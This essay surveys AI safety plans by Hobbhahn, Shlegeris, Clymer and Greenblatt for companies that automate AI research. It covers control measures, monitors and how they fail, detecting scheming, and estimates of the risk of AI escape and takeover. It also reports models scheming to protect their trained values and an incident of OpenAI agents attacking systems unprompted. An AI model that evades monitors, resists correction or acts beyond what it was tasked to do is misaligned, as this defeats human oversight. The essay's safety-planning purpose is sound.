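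If a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, control becomes the main defence, with monitoring as the backup, and the control measures must work without relying on what the model writes. Hobbhahn wanted about a hundred times as much control research as Redwood Research had been doing, with companies applying it to their best agents in realistic conditions. He saw an unsolved problem in how companies test these measures, with one team playing the scheming AI and another defending against it. An attacking team that knows everything about the defences will almost certainly win, so he suggested giving it only what a model would have in real use. He also wanted developers to tell others immediately if their models' reasoning stopped being readable, since a strong reasoner is much more alarming when nobody can follow its reasoning.

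Hobbhahn also thought companies needed to understand scheming much better than they did. He proposed searching 100 million real model responses for signs of it, which he thought would take little effort for anyone with the data. He wanted to know which training methods reduce scheming and which only make it harder to detect. He also wanted companies to decide in advance when they would retrain a model that schemes and when they would discard it.

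More than a year later, Apollo Research still had no answer to the main questions of whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the organisation had moved its main effort from testing existing models to studying how scheming arises, since tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. In September 2026 Hobbhahn warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. A company that reached the 2027 milestone on schedule might have to judge its first automated researcher with weaker tests than he had hoped.

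Everything else in Layer 1 depends on evaluations, because without them a company can't tell whether its monitors and control measures work. Hobbhahn guessed that building the tests would take at least as much effort as building the safeguards. He wanted companies to test what models tend to do as well as what they can do, for example by giving them tempting chances to seize power and seeing whether they take them. He wanted some results presented in careful papers and others in demonstrations that a policymaker can grasp at once.

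Hobbhahn would follow RAND's security recommendations by default and choose among them where time is short. Like Stein-Perlman, he warned that a company must start on the slowest measures before they seem necessary. He also wanted security staff to get new models about three months before release and use them to find and fix weaknesses. He said he was not a security expert and asked for a better strategy from someone who was.

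### Layer 2

The second layer begins with improving the alignment methods that companies already use. Training on human or AI feedback had worked better than Hobbhahn expected in 2020, and models schemed in tests to protect some of the values it had instilled. He took this as a sign that the methods shape models more deeply than some people thought, and also as a new danger, because a model that defends its values may resist correction. He wanted training that keeps models open to correction and stops them from pursuing long-term aims of their own.

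The safety training a model needs may depend on who uses it. Training a public chatbot to refuse harmful requests could make it less likely to accept correction. A model that only trusted staff use may not need that training.

The next priorities are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on work they couldn't check unaided. Hobbhahn likes both fields but ranks them lower because he assumes neither will have a breakthrough and thinks it is too risky to get the fundamentals right first with only two or three years left. He thinks their results can support a case for safety that rests mainly on other evidence. He still wants researchers to apply the best methods to realistic problems, for example by building a monitor for a company's most capable model. He also wondered whether people should stop running most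 experiments and instead write a hundred project proposals for the first automated researchers to carry out.

Herd writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that the responses to the post convinced him the field needs better plans for alignment itself. One commenter on the post warned against leaving alignment to the second layer, because control can fail and detecting a scheming model helps only if the company then stops using it. Under pressure from rivals, a company might keep using a model it clearly knows is scheming. The commenter proposed training models above all to follow instructions, and leaving out ethical training that could make them resist correction. But companies that sell their models need them to refuse harmful requests from customers.

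Layer 2 also covers openness and culture. Hobbhahn wanted a company to explain its full plan, including how much risk its leaders accept, first to its own decision-makers, then to outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and then to the public. He also wanted the kind of safety culture that he thought existed only in the military, if anywhere, but doubted that companies could build one in time. If they can't, leaders should at least agree on what evidence would make them pause, and look for it. A company that cannot trust its culture would have to restrict most of its employees.

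He also wanted companies to test models throughout development, since a capable model could do harm before its training ends. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents because they arose much earlier in development. It recommends that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

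### Problems with the plan

Hobbhahn criticised his own plan, and some of his objections are serious. He never says how much risk he expects, where it comes from or how much a company should accept. He suggested that someone start from a fixed safety budget and a level of risk, then work out which measures would fit the budget and how much each would help.

In the comments, one reader objected to Hobbhahn's statement that any plan without all of Layer 1 would very likely end in catastrophe. The reader thought that a company that kept its AI's reasoning readable and monitored it would very likely prevent the first research AI from scheming successfully, even with no other control measures. Hobbhahn backed down and said only that leaving out a measure would exceed the risk he was willing to take, which is a much weaker claim. He gave no figure for that risk, so a company can't tell which measures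 it could drop and still stay within it.

No one knows whether the safeguards fail independently, either. Suppose two monitors each miss one bad action in ten. Together they miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same actions. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out, for example, whether monitors that read a model's output fail in the same cases as probes that look inside it. Much of Layer 1 depends on readable reasoning, so losing it would weaken several safeguards at once. Control measures that work without readable reasoning are therefore especially valuable.

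The plan also asks for things that the company may refuse. Hobbhahn saw that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might be equally unwilling to spend more on readable reasoning, since both slow its research. If computing power is scarce, doubling the amount each automated researcher uses halves the number the company can run. Asking leaders to agree on when to pause raises the same difficulty. A company that finds its model scheming may need far longer than three months to fix it, and the plan doesn't say what to do when the time runs out.

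### The alternative that relies on governments

A commenter, Akash, thought the post really described what to do if governments stay out. He found this assumption plausible but pointed out that it excludes any work to make governments more likely to step in, or to do something useful if they did. The omission is odd because Hobbhahn's own scenario has the US government and military protecting the project, yet neither layer includes anything designed to bring that about.

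Akash sketched a plan for the opposite case, in which technical measures are not enough and only governments can slow the race and greatly improve security. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities and choose people to brief senior officials. The briefers would rehearse their answers to objections. Researchers would also help governments notice emergencies and respond in time, and would have proposals ready, such as a single national or international project or ways to verify an agreement, in case politicians suddenly became worried. Companies that had fallen behind would need a plan too. They might merge with the leader to help it, or join an effort to make governments take the risk seriously, even if this required sacrifices.

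Akash thought it very uncertain whether governments would move too slowly for a two-year timeline, noting that ChatGPT had drawn the US government into AI policy faster than many people expected and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had quickly led to the Patriot Act. Other commenters added that a sudden rise in government interest might make a treaty possible, and that only governments could ease the international tensions that such powerful AI would cause. One preferred a different goal, in which companies would use the AI they have to speed up work on governance and governments would ban building systems vastly smarter than people.

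Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write out the government plan in full. In September 2026 he did part of the plan's work by testifying on scheming before a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley and Andy Kim.

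## Shlegeris's plan for ten concerned employees at a careless company

Hobbhahn's January 2025 plan imagines a company that promises to carry out a safety plan. Later that month, Shlegeris wrote *Ten people on the inside* about a company that makes no such promise, where about ten employees worry that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. His advice is for those employees and any outsiders who could help them, because the company's leaders aren't asking for advice.

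### Four regimes of caution

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris sorts the situations an AI company might be in by how much it will do about misalignment:

- Safety case. The developer holds itself to a standard so strict that AI would pose very little risk overall if every developer did the same.
- Rushed reasonable developer. The developer takes the risk seriously but is in such a hurry that it can't add safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution.
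- Rushed unreasonable developer. The developer is bad at adding safeguards and won't put much effort into them.
- Existential war. The developer is fighting an enemy, perhaps another country or AI systems, and considers defeat as bad as AI takeover. It should then accept much bigger risks.

Shlegeris gives numbers only for the safety case regime. The chance that the developer's AI escapes in its first year of deployment should be under 1%, and it should be under 5% even if the model tries pretty hard to get past the safeguards. A company can't meet the 5% limit by arguing that its model is probably honest, because the limit assumes that it isn't. If the safeguards only just meet the 5% limit, and a model that doesn't try never escapes, the company stays under 1% only if the chance of the model trying is below 20%. He doubts that competition will let companies be this careful, though he agrees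 with Anthropic that the standard is a useful hypothetical.

Hobbhahn's company is close to the rushed reasonable developer. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris later gave an example of such a developer, which has a competitor one year behind it and thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. People advising this developer can expect it to choose the safeguards that reduce risk most relative to what it gives up for them. The ten employees can't expect this of their company because it is a rushed unreasonable developer.

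### What the ten can do

The company in the scenario claims to care about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously. Like many startups, it lets people do whatever work they are willing to do themselves, so the ten employees have a fair amount of freedom. But they have little political influence within the company, and can keep working only as long as it is easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

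Anything they propose therefore has to use few of the company's resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of its computing power. Their proposals also must not make colleagues' work harder, or the company will reverse them. For example, a rule that engineers must approve every action an AI agent takes would probably not last a week. A safeguard that affects other teams has to be very simple, but one that the ten run themselves can be as complicated as they like. They might build an elaborate system that reads the records of what the company's AI agents have done. Thinking about this made Shlegeris more enthusiastic about control techniques that leave most of the complexity to a single team.

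Within these limits, the ten have the same three tasks as the safety staff of a responsible company. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, which might make the company willing to do more. They can add safeguards that make the AI less likely to escape or cause other serious problems. And they can do alignment research to produce a model that they would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. Shlegeris has thought most about the safeguards, which are his field.

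The ten might find it hard to use their evidence at such a company. One commenter warned that its leaders might stop them from publishing their findings, or from doing the research at all, but added that the leaders might be just as sceptical of research done elsewhere. Another asked about whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. Shlegeris has since written, for Redwood Research, that evidence works best on a developer that shares the researchers' values and only doubts the risk. Such a developer will be grateful for evidence that persuades it. A developer that cares more about commercial success than the researchers do may accept the evidence and carry on anyway. He also expects the evidence to be confusing enough that companies can partly discredit it.

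Even if the ten employees' alignment work produced a model with good judgement, it would reduce the risk only if the company used that model for its important decisions and followed its advice. Nothing in the scenario suggests that the company would.

Shlegeris still thought the scenario deserved more attention. He thought it quite likely that, on short timelines, at least some of the competitive companies would have no more political will than the one he described, and he worried that safety researchers too often planned for a responsible developer with a large lead. He had worked out many of the ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, whose later Plan D builds on the scenario. One commenter cautioned that alignment plans vary hugely in how much good they could do, so the best choice may be a plan that works only in a minority of possible futures.

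### One careless leader or several careless companies

What outsiders should do depends on who else is building powerful AI. Shlegeris considers two cases. In the first, a careless company is clearly ahead of all others. In the second, many companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time, and some are careless. He finds the first case quite plausible, and thinks that if many companies reach that point together, some will very likely be careless.

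If the careless company is the leader, its AI is the main danger. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies further behind should perhaps put less effort into making their own AI safe and more into research that the leader could adopt. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten employees should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company. They should give up on using its models for research that benefits everyone, because people at more careful companies can do that research.

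In both cases Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside the careless company than inside it. Outsiders can do much of the ten employees' work in advance, for example by developing safeguards that a small team can run on a low budget. This is an important part of why Redwood Research works on AI control.

The advice for a careless leader is hard to follow because companies keep their best results private, so a company may not know whether it is behind, or how far. If it neglects its own safeguards to help the supposed leader, and then turns out to be level, it has added to the danger. One commenter doubted that any company would yield to a rival it considered irresponsible. The commenter thought it might help if companies could prove they were ahead without revealing how, and could make enforceable promises to yield to any rival that proved it was ahead.

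### How much computing power they would get

Commenters argued about the 3% figure. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, the ten are 1% of them and might expect 1% of the computing power. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure thought the ten could get more than 1%, because the company could justify much of their work on other grounds. For example, it might want someone to monitor how its staff use AI anyway, or to train a model that gives good forecasts and advice.

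Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but ended at about 0.3%. He argued that the ten would not be a team that needs a lot of computing power to make models more capable, and that the company would presumably find their work less useful than its other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it. He would go up to about 1% if someone had picked the ten carefully, but he saw no reason to assume this.

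Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but the commenter said OpenAI then withdrew the offer. The commenter suggested calculating 3% of a company's spending on computing power and asking whether a careless company would give up that much.

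Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis whose AI chips belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, illustrates the amounts involved. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site's computing hardware needs an estimated 946 megawatts and has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The site cost an estimated $35.8 billion.

| Share for the ten | Power | Equivalent in H100 chips | Share of the site's cost |
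|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28 megawatts | 33,400 | $1.07 billion |
| 1% | 9.5 megawatts | 11,100 | $358 million |
| 0.3% | 2.8 megawatts | 3,300 | $107 million |

The figures are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the actual power of a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, so 3% of Colossus 2 could easily be 20 megawatts or 40. The site's capacity also doesn't equal any one company's total, because SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use it, and Anthropic has an even larger site with Amazon in New Carlisle.

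Still, a company seems unlikely to give a billion dollars' worth of hardware to ten people whose worries it doesn't share. The lowest estimate seems much more realistic, and it would give each of them the equivalent of more than 300 H100s. Shah thought they could do useful safety work with that, so he didn't consider the disagreement very important.

The ten employees' share of the company's computing power matters more for monitoring than for research. A larger data centre gives them more chips for experiments, but it also runs more AI for them to watch. Suppose the company's own agents use half of its computing power. With 3% of the total, the ten could use 6% as much computing power for monitoring as the agents use. With 0.3%, they could use only 0.6% as much, and would have to use very small monitors or check only a sample of what the agents do.

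### Whether colleagues would put up with it

Shah's biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making anyone's work harder. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated a large company's systems are. Even asking colleagues for information takes their time. Another commenter agreed, adding that people tend to get a system barely working and then move on. Anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

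One reply was that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company uses internally. Shah did make an exception for monitoring internal AI asynchronously, which means reviewing its actions afterwards instead of holding up each one until a monitor approves it. He expected this to cause colleagues only a little extra work, especially if the ten also produced analyses that the company found useful. But checking afterwards can't stop a model that does its damage quickly, so it works better against one that needs days or weeks to carry out a plan.

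Another commenter listed ways the ten could fail even at tasks that need few resources. The company might keep its teams from sharing information, so the ten would have to ask each risky project's team to audit its own work. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or it might automate so much of the work that a small trusted group could build superintelligence without the ten knowing.

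Shah thought the first of these could happen without anyone deciding on it. He thought information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless it works hard to prevent this. The secret project is more worrying, because safeguards on the systems the ten can see would not cover it. It also becomes easier to run as AI takes over more of the research.

One commenter proposed making the plan more robust with safeguards that also improve the product, such as a system that catches jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), so that the company would have its own reason to keep them. Another suggested that if the ten could not make things go well, they could at least try to avert the very worst outcomes. Shlegeris's side accepted that some of the ten would need to be better at getting things done, and more politically skilled, than most safety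 researchers. The number of people is therefore a misleading measure of what a company has, since ten without those skills might achieve very little.

### Whether worried staff should stay

Shlegeris argues that ten people are much better than none, which seems to give safety researchers at careless companies a reason to stay. A commenter asked whether that meant fewer of them should resign in protest. Shlegeris replied that he had talked to many people who left because they thought their company wasn't cautious enough, and that he wouldn't describe most of them as protesting. They had mainly found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on the person's skills. He doesn't apply this to Anthropic, where he thinks many others would try to add reasonable safeguards,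 so one more person makes much less difference.

The replies disagreed about why people had left. One commenter thought only one or two had resigned over poor safety policies, and that none of those had believed they could usefully stay. Another counted around six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee said he had left partly because he considered its leadership untrustworthy, but not because of its safety policies. He wanted the company to improve its security, but said that if poor security had been his reason for leaving, he would first have checked what security it had and objected internally.

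These reasons matter because people who leave know more about the company than those who advise them to stay. One commenter pointed out that they had presumably considered whether they could make its models safer, and that their leaving suggests they thought they couldn't. But Shlegeris wants people who will put up with an unpleasant workplace so that they can install safeguards when the dangerous models arrive, and who will prepare for that now. Whether someone could do better research by leaving is a separate question. One reply argued that staying is viable for people willing to work on safeguards in this way, even if it isn't for those who want to do original research.

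Another commenter thought that whether to stay depended on what else the person could do. A researcher who can only make small, inoffensive changes at a careless company may achieve more at a careful one, and a public resignation can also send a valuable message. Shlegeris's case for staying is therefore strongest for someone who is good at practical work inside a large organisation and whose company has almost nobody else to do it.

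### Shlegeris's later doubts

Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about the plan. In his later post for Redwood Research, he still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees with easy-to-implement safeguards will be an important source of safety, but he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He worries that taking the companies' point of view had led him to think too much about what people with little influence can do, and too little about how to achieve major changes. He had already told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably deal with most of the problem, but that companies were much less willing to adopt them than he once thought.

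Employees can get more from a company by threatening to resign. If enough valuable people do so, even implicitly, the company may agree to commit a certain amount of resources to safety and let them choose how to use it. Because they work there, they can choose well and check whether the company keeps its word. This gives staff a reason to stay that doesn't depend on being careful not to upset their colleagues. But the threat would not work for the original ten if the company would be glad to see them go. They would first have to persuade people the company can't easily replace to join them.

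Pressure can also come from people who understand the risks less well, such as other employees, the public or regulators. A company will then adopt whatever satisfies them, which may not make its AI safer. Shlegeris concludes that safety advocates should sometimes ask for a measure because outsiders can understand and check it, even if another measure would reduce the risk more for the same money or effort. He doesn't expect regulators to solve the problem by limiting the risk itself. He expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than regulate.

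A commenter on the later post wanted a set of cheap safeguards that companies could simply pick up and use, but feared that AI agents' improving hacking skills would undo much of the benefit. The commenter said that many monitors and other control measures have weaknesses that a capable hacker could exploit. Companies also regularly test models that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, giving them targets to attack while monitoring them less closely.

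## Clymer's plan for a responsible developer facing extreme risk

Shlegeris's ten employees have to work around their leaders. In the same month, January 2025, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research wrote a plan for a company whose leaders share those employees' concerns. His post, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, calls the company Magma, a name Karnofsky had used. Magma's only aim is to prevent catastrophes in which AI systems, or people using them, take power from democratic governments, and it will do dangerous things if they serve that aim.

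Clymer assumes that Magma is within a few months of the most capable developers and that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years. Better software alone might then produce vastly superhuman AI within another year. Magma doesn't know how hard it will be to make such AI safe. Clymer thinks this uncertainty weakens the case for relying entirely on a campaign to shut AI development down, which makes most sense if safety is very hard. Unlike Hobbhahn, he sets no limit on how much delay the company will accept. He describes the post as an informal summary of a worldview.

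### Where Magma could end up

Clymer plans only as far as the point where Magma's staff lose most of their influence or face a completely different situation. He sees three main ways of getting there:

- Obsolete researchers. Magma builds AI that can take over its research, including safety research, and its technical staff can retire.
- A long coordinated pause. The leading developers stop together for more than about four months.
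- Self-destruction. Magma slows down alone and eventually lets its rivals overtake it.

To make its human researchers obsolete, Magma needs AI researchers that will do as well as people would have at working out how to make superhuman AI safe. It doesn't have to solve that problem before handing it over. Clymer requires the AI to be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them to account. It must also be at least as capable in everything that matters for safety, including wisdom and the ability to foresee how its work will affect society. He later wrote an essay on handing the work to AI.

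Magma would reach several milestones. First, AI makes Magma's software research three times as fast as in 2024, which Clymer thinks might make overall AI progress 1.5 times as fast. Next, Magma develops its first dangerous AI, meaning a system that would add more than about a 0.3% risk of extreme catastrophe if Magma did nothing but scale as fast as possible. Later, AI can automate all the software work of AI development, and Magma starts deferring to it on how fast to scale. Staff might still discover that deferring was a mistake and correct it, but they would need to do so before the AI became what Clymer calls superdangerous, with a risk above 50% under the same conditions.

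Clymer would much prefer a pause. Without one, people would be leaving the creation of superhuman minds to AI agents that had only just come into existence. A pause could happen at any time, and it would let people enjoy the benefits of roughly human-level AI before going further.

If Magma won't automate its research and its rivals won't stop, its last option is self-destruction, which means choosing to let other developers overtake it. This frees people and computing power for safety work and takes some pressure off the front-runners. It also makes Magma's warnings more believable, because Magma has given up its position to make them. Greenblatt once called this self-immolation, and a 2026 roadmap for leading companies also describes a developer making this choice.

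### Scale first, slow down later

Clymer's first rule of thumb is that Magma should improve its models at close to full speed until AI has roughly tripled the speed of Magma's software research. Magma can work on safety before then, as long as this slows it by no more than about 5%. Clymer admits that this sounds reckless.

His reason is that scaling early on has large benefits and little downside. Better models provide more AI labour, more convincing demonstrations of risk and more relevant subjects for safety research. They also attract investment and give Magma more influence over government and industry. At this stage, the models are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe. Clymer also expects too little political will for other developers to slow down if Magma did.

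As Magma's models improve, the case for advancing them further weakens. Each advance carries more risk, and competition becomes more dangerous. Demonstrations of risk don't become much more convincing, and safety problems start to limit how much reliable work Magma can get from its AI. Clymer concludes that Magma should probably slow down a lot at some point after the threefold speed-up, but finds it hard to say when.

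The second rule, which follows from the same reasoning, is that Magma should spend most of its safety effort preparing for later models as long as current ones pose little extreme risk. It should still do some work on current models, to protect its reputation and to learn from real use. After the speed-up, current models deserve a larger share of the effort, because a stolen or leaked model could speed up other developers' research and Magma will rely on its own AI for much of its work.

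By late 2026 Anthropic had probably reached this point or come close to it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, which is above the 1.5-fold acceleration that Clymer had matched to a threefold speed-up in software research. However, Lorica notes that some ways of analysing the benchmarks give an acceleration of only 1.1 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) inferred from METR's estimate that software was improving at two to three times its earlier pace. She reasoned that software must have sped up more than the models as a whole, because their progress also depends on computing power.

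Clymer called his threefold figure fairly arbitrary, and a company could easily pass it without noticing. METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about much of the evidence.

Clymer's assumption that models would still pose little extreme risk at this stage has held up so far. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low. But that may soon change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He says the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

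### What to prepare first

Clymer's third rule is that most preparation should go toward raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and security. He chose these by considering how much safety a measure adds for the resources it takes, whether other developers could use it too, and how much it benefits from starting early.

Clymer ranks raising awareness first. He says Magma, the developer in his plan, should publish what it learns about misalignment and explain plainly what may be coming. Clymer thought it plausible that within four years developers would build AI able to overpower humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat an 18th-century militia, and he complained that no AI company seemed to be saying so.

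The case for getting ready to use AI is that most safety research could happen in the last few months, so anything that makes those months more productive is very valuable. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for the last eight months of a three-year timeline, those months produce as much as 80 ordinary ones, and the first 28 account for only about a quarter of the total. The tenfold figure is only Clymer's example, though, and AI would also speed up work on more capable models.

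Clymer fears that a company would waste much of this help, because very few people have thought hard about how to judge whether safety research is good. He therefore proposes that Magma improve its safety tests and its methods for supervising work that people struggle to check. It should also keep faithful records of what its AI agents do on its servers, and learn to train agents well when each judgement of their work takes a lot of resources, as good judgements of safety research will.

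Clymer, like Stein-Perlman, puts protecting a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that makes it work, ahead of protecting research ideas. A spy can get an idea out of a person, but not the weights, because nobody can recite them. A thief who steals a model that can do research also gets a steady supply of new ideas.

Magma can add many protections gradually, and even partial ones help by keeping out weaker attackers. Others, such as security features built into chips and checks on hardware suppliers, take years to prepare. Governments may demand extreme security less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous, so Clymer also wants research into ways of adding it quickly, such as hardware that limits how much data can leave a site. Government agencies would have to help from the start, since they know the most advanced methods of attack. He favours measures that other companies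 can copy, because thieves will go to the developer with the weakest security.

Clymer gives lower priority to defending the rest of the world against dangerous AI. Such a defence will probably need AI about as capable as the attacker, and that AI should be able to work out much of the defence itself. Early on, Magma can win customers in important places, such as the military and government. A commenter thought it would be hard to gain a share of markets like software for electricity grids.

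### The argument for staying at the frontier

Clymer's first rule assumes that a responsible company can reduce risk more from the frontier than from behind it. Bowman made the same assumption when he called staying close to the frontier perhaps Anthropic's top priority. The argument has four premises:

- Good safety research needs access to the best models.
- A company with leading models has more influence over governments and other companies.
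- Rivals will advance at about the same speed whatever the company does.
- The company will move its effort to safety when the danger becomes serious.

The claim about access has good support. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a company can sometimes study a model without building it. Clymer suggests that Magma could merge with a leading developer or get access to its internal systems. Both options require the leader's cooperation, which Magma may not get.

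Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how one company might influence others. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, so a company may not need to lead to have influence.

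The usual objection is that a responsible company at the frontier speeds everyone up. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Clymer lists added competitive pressure among the risks that Magma's own AI creates. Clymer still considers the harm small at first, because others wouldn't slow down if Magma did. But rivals that wouldn't slow down may still speed up to catch a strong competitor. Google, for example, put far more effort into chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Clymer also suggests that Magma release models to earn revenue and attract investment, which shows rivals what is possible and how much money it makes.

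If Magma's presence brings dangerous AI forward by several months, everyone loses that much time to prepare, and Magma's safety work would have to be worth more than the lost time. Neither Clymer nor Amodei estimates the size of this loss, although the case for the first rule depends on it. A company that keeps up with the leaders probably causes a smaller loss than one that sets the pace.

Magma will shift its effort to safety at the right time because Clymer has defined it as a company that cares only about extreme risk. Michael Dickens doubted that a real company would do the same. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025), he noted that AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign most of them to making models more capable. He expected companies to use human-level AI researchers in the same way. The leading company could keep saying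 it had no time to stop, since the second-placed company would be at most a few months behind. He thought a company that intends to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

A reply to Dickens argued that spending a fixed share of resources on alignment might be enough. A company that always spent 5% would get far more alignment research once AI did the work, and a shortage of computing power might hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. Safety could then keep pace with capabilities, but this does little for a company that starts out behind on safety. The commenter also thought that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would help enormously but was unlikely to happen.

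A commenter on Clymer's post thought Magma sounded most like Anthropic, whose recent conduct gives both sides some evidence. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down now that their models are speeding up research. This is roughly when Clymer's rules would have Magma consider slowing down. But the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own was giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. The slowdown would need other companies and governments to take part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has much more to lose by slowing down than it did when it was smaller. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, quotes Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September. Benton said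 many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

### A developer six months ahead

Clymer gives no staffing figures, but his rules imply some. Suppose Magma has 1,000 technical staff and is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Before the threefold speed-up, it may give up at most 5% of its speed. If safety work takes people and computing power in equal proportion, about 50 people can work on it.

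Magma could spare more people if those people used little computing power. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Moving 97 people would leave 90.3% of the labour, so software progress would continue at about 95% of its previous speed. Most of the 97 would prepare for future systems, and a few would work on current ones.

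After the speed-up, Magma should first try to arrange a pause. If that looks hopeless, Clymer would have it stay in the race and aim to automate its research, since no competitor is about to overtake it. Magma can still use its lead for safety work. The lead lasts a year if it moves half its staff and computing power to safety and its progress halves, or six months if it moves everything. Both choices provide 6,000 person-months of safety work. Continuing at half speed gives researchers more time and newer models to study, while a complete stop keeps the models from becoming more dangerous.

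A commenter on *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* guessed, with very low confidence, that the risk would be about 40% with a token safety effort and 20% with a well-run one-year pause. The commenter considered the pause equivalent to spending two years with half the staff and computing power on safety. Magma's lead is long enough for only half of either option. Magma would have to fall six months behind its rival to complete the full year's pause, or persuade the rival to slow down too.

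If Magma were six months behind a reckless leader, Clymer would tentatively advise it to choose self-destruction, which might mean that it stops improving its models, puts its chips and staff on safety, and presses governments to step in. The leader might be about to fully automate its research, leaving Magma only a few months to influence what happens. If Magma kept racing, officials might think it only wanted to slow the leader so that it could catch up.

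One commenter on *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* thought other companies would ignore a lagging developer that shut down. The commenter saw perhaps a 15% chance that the most important players would listen if the leader shut down after its AI had done something extremely dangerous. If so, shutting down would do the most good at the leading company, which Clymer advises to stay in the race. Another commenter thought a company that gives up should spend everything it has left on safety research or lobbying instead of closing, which might help quite a lot even if its rivals ignored it.

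## Plans A to D and S: tiers by political will, with estimates of takeover risk

Clymer's responsible company would much rather join a coordinated pause than race, but no company can arrange a pause alone. In October 2025 Greenblatt sorted safety strategies by political will, meaning how much sacrifice and delay companies and governments will accept to reduce the risk. His strategies range from Plan A, where there is enough political will that governments could agree on an international slowdown, to Plan D, where there is almost none and companies race while a few worried employees do what they can.

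The AI Futures Project expanded the scheme in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which has Greenblatt as one of six authors. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China carry out Plan A and delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people at everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it.

### Who acts in each plan

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner has to choose a plan in 2029. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how long it would take under each plan to get from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Hamamoto (2026) reports his figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives.

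- Plan A, a verified slowdown. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each inspects the other's data centres. The transition takes about six years.
- Plan B, holding back rivals. The United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to widen its lead and spends that lead on safety. The transition takes about two years if the sabotage is limited to cyberattacks and supply chains, or three if it includes physical attacks.
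- Plan C, spending the lead. The leading company gives up some of its lead to work on safety. The transition takes about 1.1 years, or 1.5 in a variant called C+, in which the US government also regulates companies at home.
- Plan D, a race. Companies automate their research at almost full speed and may put as little as 1% of their resources into safety. The transition takes about a year. In Greenblatt's original version, about ten people in each company try to add safeguards, like the employees in Shlegeris's scenario.
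- Plan S, a shutdown. Governments halt progress on the most capable AI for at least a few years, though people can keep using existing models. Lifland gives no figure.

On these rounded figures, Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D. If Plan C is much safer, the main reason must be how the company uses its people and computing power. The authors have some sympathy for Plan S but think it would be unstable and hard to get support for.

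In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described sketches of Plans B, C and D in which the United States negotiates with China but won't let it check American compliance, and China refuses to sign. Plan A therefore depends on American companies letting Chinese inspectors into their data centres.

### How Plan A would work

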